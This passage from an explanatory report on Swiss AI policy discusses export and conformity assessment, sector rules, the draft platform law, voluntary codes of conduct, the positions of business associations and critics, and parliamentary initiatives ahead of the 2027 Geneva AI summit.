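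The law firm VISCHER considers the export problem limited. It argues that most Swiss companies selling in the EU do not offer high-risk AI, and that those that do can have it assessed there. They would need a second assessment only if Switzerland required one too, and the firm does not expect Switzerland to introduce one for AI alone. Extending the mutual recognition agreement (MRA) to cover AI would require Switzerland to adopt the Act's product requirements, a step VISCHER thought made little sense.

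The argument is convincing for software that needs no product assessment in Switzerland. It is weaker for lifts and other products that already need one. Their makers might avoid some duplication by using an EU body for every assessment, because the MRA recognises assessments from either side where its chapters are up to date, but Swiss assessment bodies would then lose the work. VISCHER gave no figures for its claim that most exporters are unaffected.

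## Can sector rules and voluntary codes cover the rest, and who disagrees?

Swiss sector rules already govern some of the riskiest uses of AI, including driverless vehicles and diagnostic software. But most deal with safety and reliability, so they offer less protection against unfair treatment by an AI system. Voluntary codes could fill part of this gap, but only at companies that sign them.

### What sector rules cover today

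OFCOM surveyed federal agencies in 2024 and found that AI raised similar problems in every field: decisions that nobody can explain, data protection and discrimination. The agencies ranked these problems differently because their tasks differ. In October 2026, OFCOM published a second report, based on a survey of all federal agencies, which summarizes current and planned measures in fields such as transport, energy, health and media.

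Transport has some of the most specific rules. Since March 2025 a binding federal ordinance has allowed three kinds of automated driving. On motorways, drivers may let an approved system take over, but they must be ready to resume control. Driverless vehicles may use officially approved routes while a person monitors them from a control centre. Cars with nobody inside may also park themselves in designated car parks.

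Health rules are binding too, but they were not written with AI in mind. Under the Medical Devices Ordinance, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis. A program that looks for tumours in X-ray images therefore needs a conformity assessment, generally by an outside body, whether or not it uses AI. Software that only schedules appointments is normally not covered, even though it could put some patients at a disadvantage.

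In finance, the main text on AI is guidance that the financial market supervisor, FINMA, published in December 2024. It warns banks and insurers about unreliable, biased or unexplainable models and about dependence on outside suppliers. The guidance creates no new duties. Existing law already requires institutions to manage their risks properly, and the guidance shows what FINMA looks for when it checks whether they do.

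The energy sector has no comparable text on AI. Since July 2024, electricity companies have had to meet a binding minimum standard for IT security, but this matters for AI only where AI is part of their systems.

These rules would do little for a job applicant whom an employer's AI tool ranked near the bottom. The Medical Devices Ordinance would not cover a hospital's recruiting software. FINMA might ask whether a bank controls its risks, but it does not enforce equal treatment in hiring. Employers in every sector recruit staff, so no single sector's authority is responsible for the problem. This is the best argument for some general rules, and the Federal Council has accepted it at least for matters central to fundamental rights.

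### The planned law on platforms and search engines

A separate bill would add binding rules for recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos people see and are one of the most widespread uses of AI. According to BAKOM's *Vorentwurf des Bundesgesetzes über Kommunikationsplattformen und Suchmaschinen (VE-KomPG)* (2025), the official explanation of the first draft, the bill's main aim is to strengthen users' rights against very large platforms and search engines. The FOJ was counting on this law when it judged the existing protection of democratic debate sufficient.

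The government had planned the draft for 2024, but the consultation ran from October 2025 to February 2026, and the Federal Council presented the results on 14 October 2026. Bilanz's *Plattformregulierung* (2026), a commentary by the journalist Olivia Ruffiner, describes the revised draft, which covers services that at least 10% of the population, roughly 900,000 people, use every month. These services would have to disclose how their recommender systems work, keep a public archive of advertisements, give reasons for deleting content or blocking accounts, and name a legal representative in Switzerland.

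The Federal Council tightened the draft after the consultation. Users could report any content they believe to be illegal, whereas the first version covered only certain offences, such as hate speech. Platforms could no longer show minors personalised advertising, and would have to both analyse and reduce risks to young people. The government has decided not to ban minors from social media for now, according to ICTjournal's *Réseaux sociaux* (2026).

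Ruffiner still considers the draft weak. The main objection is that platforms should have to analyse their risks in general, not only those for young people. The consumer federation of French-speaking Switzerland (FRC) was more positive about the first version. Its *Consultation 2024/65* (2026) supported the draft's aim and general content and called a legal framework long overdue.

Business associations agreed with the aim but objected to the means. The federation economiesuisse called for a lean law limited to minimum procedural standards, and considered OFCOM's powers and the potential fines and website blocking excessive (*Réglementation des plateformes*, 2026). Swico (2026), the association of the Swiss digital industry, also rejected blocking, which it considered a disproportionate interference with fundamental rights, and wanted changes to the fines, which could reach 6% of a company's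 worldwide annual turnover.

Swico welcomed Switzerland's choice not to copy the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Because many large platforms already have to follow that law in the EU, Swico proposed that OFCOM accept their existing measures if those measures achieve the same results as the Swiss rules. AI companies could ask for a similar arrangement if the Swiss AI rules require a risk assessment like the one they already prepare for the EU.

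The platform law is still a draft, and Parliament could change it. If the fines remain, Switzerland could have stricter penalties in its platform law than in its general AI rules, which might not include any.

### How far can voluntary codes go?

OFCOM is to draw up a plan to implement the non-binding measures, covering everything the legislation leaves out. The plan is due by the end of 2026, as Mondaq noted after the 2025 decision, but in its October 2026 update OFCOM still describes it as work to be done and gives no date.

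OFCOM published a guide for associations and companies that want to write their own AI code of conduct. It offers ready-made passages at three levels of detail and suggests a process for drawing up the commitments. The guide is voluntary and creates no duties.

Compliance with a voluntary code could be much easier to check if the code is detailed. Suppose an association of recruitment agencies uses the guide to write a code. If the code only promises that members will use AI responsibly, an applicant could hardly check whether an agency had kept that promise. An applicant could check if the code committed members to telling applicants when AI ranks them, testing the ranking for bias every year and answering complaints within a month.

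A job applicant would also need somewhere to complain. The Swiss media have long regulated themselves through the Swiss Press Council, which considers complaints from anyone who believes that a newspaper or broadcaster has broken the journalists' code of ethics. The council publishes its opinion, and the outlet is expected to report a finding against it, but the council cannot impose a fine or order a correction. If a newspaper passed off an AI-generated picture as a photograph, the likely consequence would be embarrassment. That can be effective against a newspaper, which depends on its readers' trust, but a recruitment agency's customers are employers, who may never hear about an applicant's complaint.

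A voluntary code can still have some legal effect. An association can write penalties into its membership rules. A company that advertises its commitment to a code and then ignores it might also violate the Unfair Competition Act, which prohibits misleading statements about one's own business. But companies with the worst practices have the least reason to sign a code, and neither measure would reach a company that never signed.

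The main advantage of voluntary codes is speed. The Swiss government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026) describes a February 2026 meeting where the media and energy industries presented their ideas for self-regulation. Participants from politics, business, academia and civil society broadly welcomed combining law with non-binding measures, because laws usually take several years and some voluntary measures can start soon. Federal Councillor Albert Rösti, who chaired the meeting, wanted room for innovation but said the protection of fundamental rights must not suffer.

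This makes codes a reasonable stopgap for the years before a law takes effect. It is a weaker argument for using them instead of a law, and the FOJ doubted that voluntary commitments alone would be enough.

### What business wants

economiesuisse has supported the government's approach from the start. When it welcomed the decision in February 2025, economiesuisse argued that existing laws can already deal with many of the questions AI raises, and it called the plan to use industry agreements far-sighted. It also quoted OFCOM's overview, which describes Switzerland's technology-neutral laws as a basically stable foundation, although OFCOM doubted that sector rules alone would be enough.

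The federation economiesuisse set out its conditions more fully in its March 2026 position paper, *KI in der Schweiz*. It accepts individual changes to existing laws where necessary, as long as they are limited and flexible. It rejects AI-specific laws, above all on the EU model, because hasty or excessive rules could stifle the technology before companies can put it to everyday use. It also wants to secure the public's trust in AI.

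This position could bring economiesuisse into conflict with the government, depending on the form of the draft. The federation could accept amendments to existing laws as the limited changes it has in mind, but a separate AI act would be harder for it to support, even if the duties were the same. The federation does not speak for every company, since the businesses OFCOM consulted had no common position.

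### What the critics want

AlgorithmWatch CH, the Swiss branch of an organisation that studies how algorithms affect society, is mainly concerned about discrimination. It considers existing protection inadequate, particularly against discrimination by private companies. The government has so far responded that the draft will contain rules on non-discrimination. The FOJ aimed to make discrimination easier to detect and left the question of a general ban to politicians.

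Better transparency may not be enough, because people who detect discrimination may still lack a clear remedy. If the job applicant discovered that the ranking tool had marked her down for being a woman, she could sue under the Gender Equality Act. No comparable law covers age or origin, so in those cases she would have to rely on more general rules, such as the Civil Code's protection of personality, and her chances would be less certain.

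AlgorithmWatch CH also criticises the slow pace, which its director, Angela Müller, attributes to lobbying. OFCOM has not explained the latest delay, so it is hard to confirm whether lobbying or a more harmless cause, such as difficult drafting, is behind it.

Other critics want a different kind of law. Swissinfo has reported a call for cross-sector rules close to the EU AI Act. In 2022, Digitale Gesellschaft, a Swiss digital rights association, proposed a general law on automated decision-making. The law would sort systems by risk, cover public bodies and companies, and let a supervisory authority impose sanctions.

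The Federal Council has rejected a general law on AI product safety, but that does not address all of these demands. Switzerland could require companies to assess their systems and could penalise violations without copying the EU's product rules. OFCOM's more extensive option for implementing the AI Convention would do roughly that. The critics and the government may therefore disagree less about the form of the law than about how many companies it should cover and what should happen to those that break it.

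### Parliament and the Geneva summit

Parliament began preparing for this debate in autumn 2026. Nearly 30 of its 246 members founded a group on AI, according to Inside IT's *Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich* (2026). Its president is Dominik Blunschy of the Centre party, and its members come from different parties and language regions. They want to learn how AI works in practice before they decide on rules for it. The group planned its first event for the winter session, followed by two events a year and visits to companies and institutions.

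The group chose its timing with the consultation on the Swiss AI rules and the international AI summit that Switzerland will host in Geneva in June 2027 in mind. It has not taken a public position on what the Swiss law should contain, though Blunschy spoke of good conditions for innovation and clear limits where necessary. Its two supporting organisations are the software company Salesforce and SwissAI, an association of AI users. Both have a stake in the rules, so it will matter whether the group also hears from people affected by AI decisions.

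Other initiatives in Parliament concern the summit rather than Swiss law. In early October, Inside IT reported that politicians from all parties wanted the Federal Council to work towards minimum standards for the risks of the most capable AI models, with Switzerland taking the lead. A motion by the Social Democrat Linda de Ventura and 14 co-signatories goes further and would instruct the Federal Council to use the summit to start negotiations on an ambitious and legally binding international agreement to control severe risks from such models.

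The Federal Council opposes the motion but partly shares its aim, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). This fits Rösti's statement in Geneva in July that Switzerland supports international regulation of AI but wants it to be as lean as possible (*Schweiz setzt auf minimale internationale KI-Regulierung*, 2026). The motion would still become binding if both chambers of Parliament approved it.

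Even then, it would not change the rules for a Swiss employer, bank or hospital. Economiesuisse, AlgorithmWatch CH and Digitale Gesellschaft have made demands about domestic law, which they can press in the consultation in spring 2027. De Ventura's motion and the cross-party appeal concern diplomacy, so they would affect Swiss law only if other countries agreed to a treaty and Switzerland ratified it, as it plans to do with the AI Convention.
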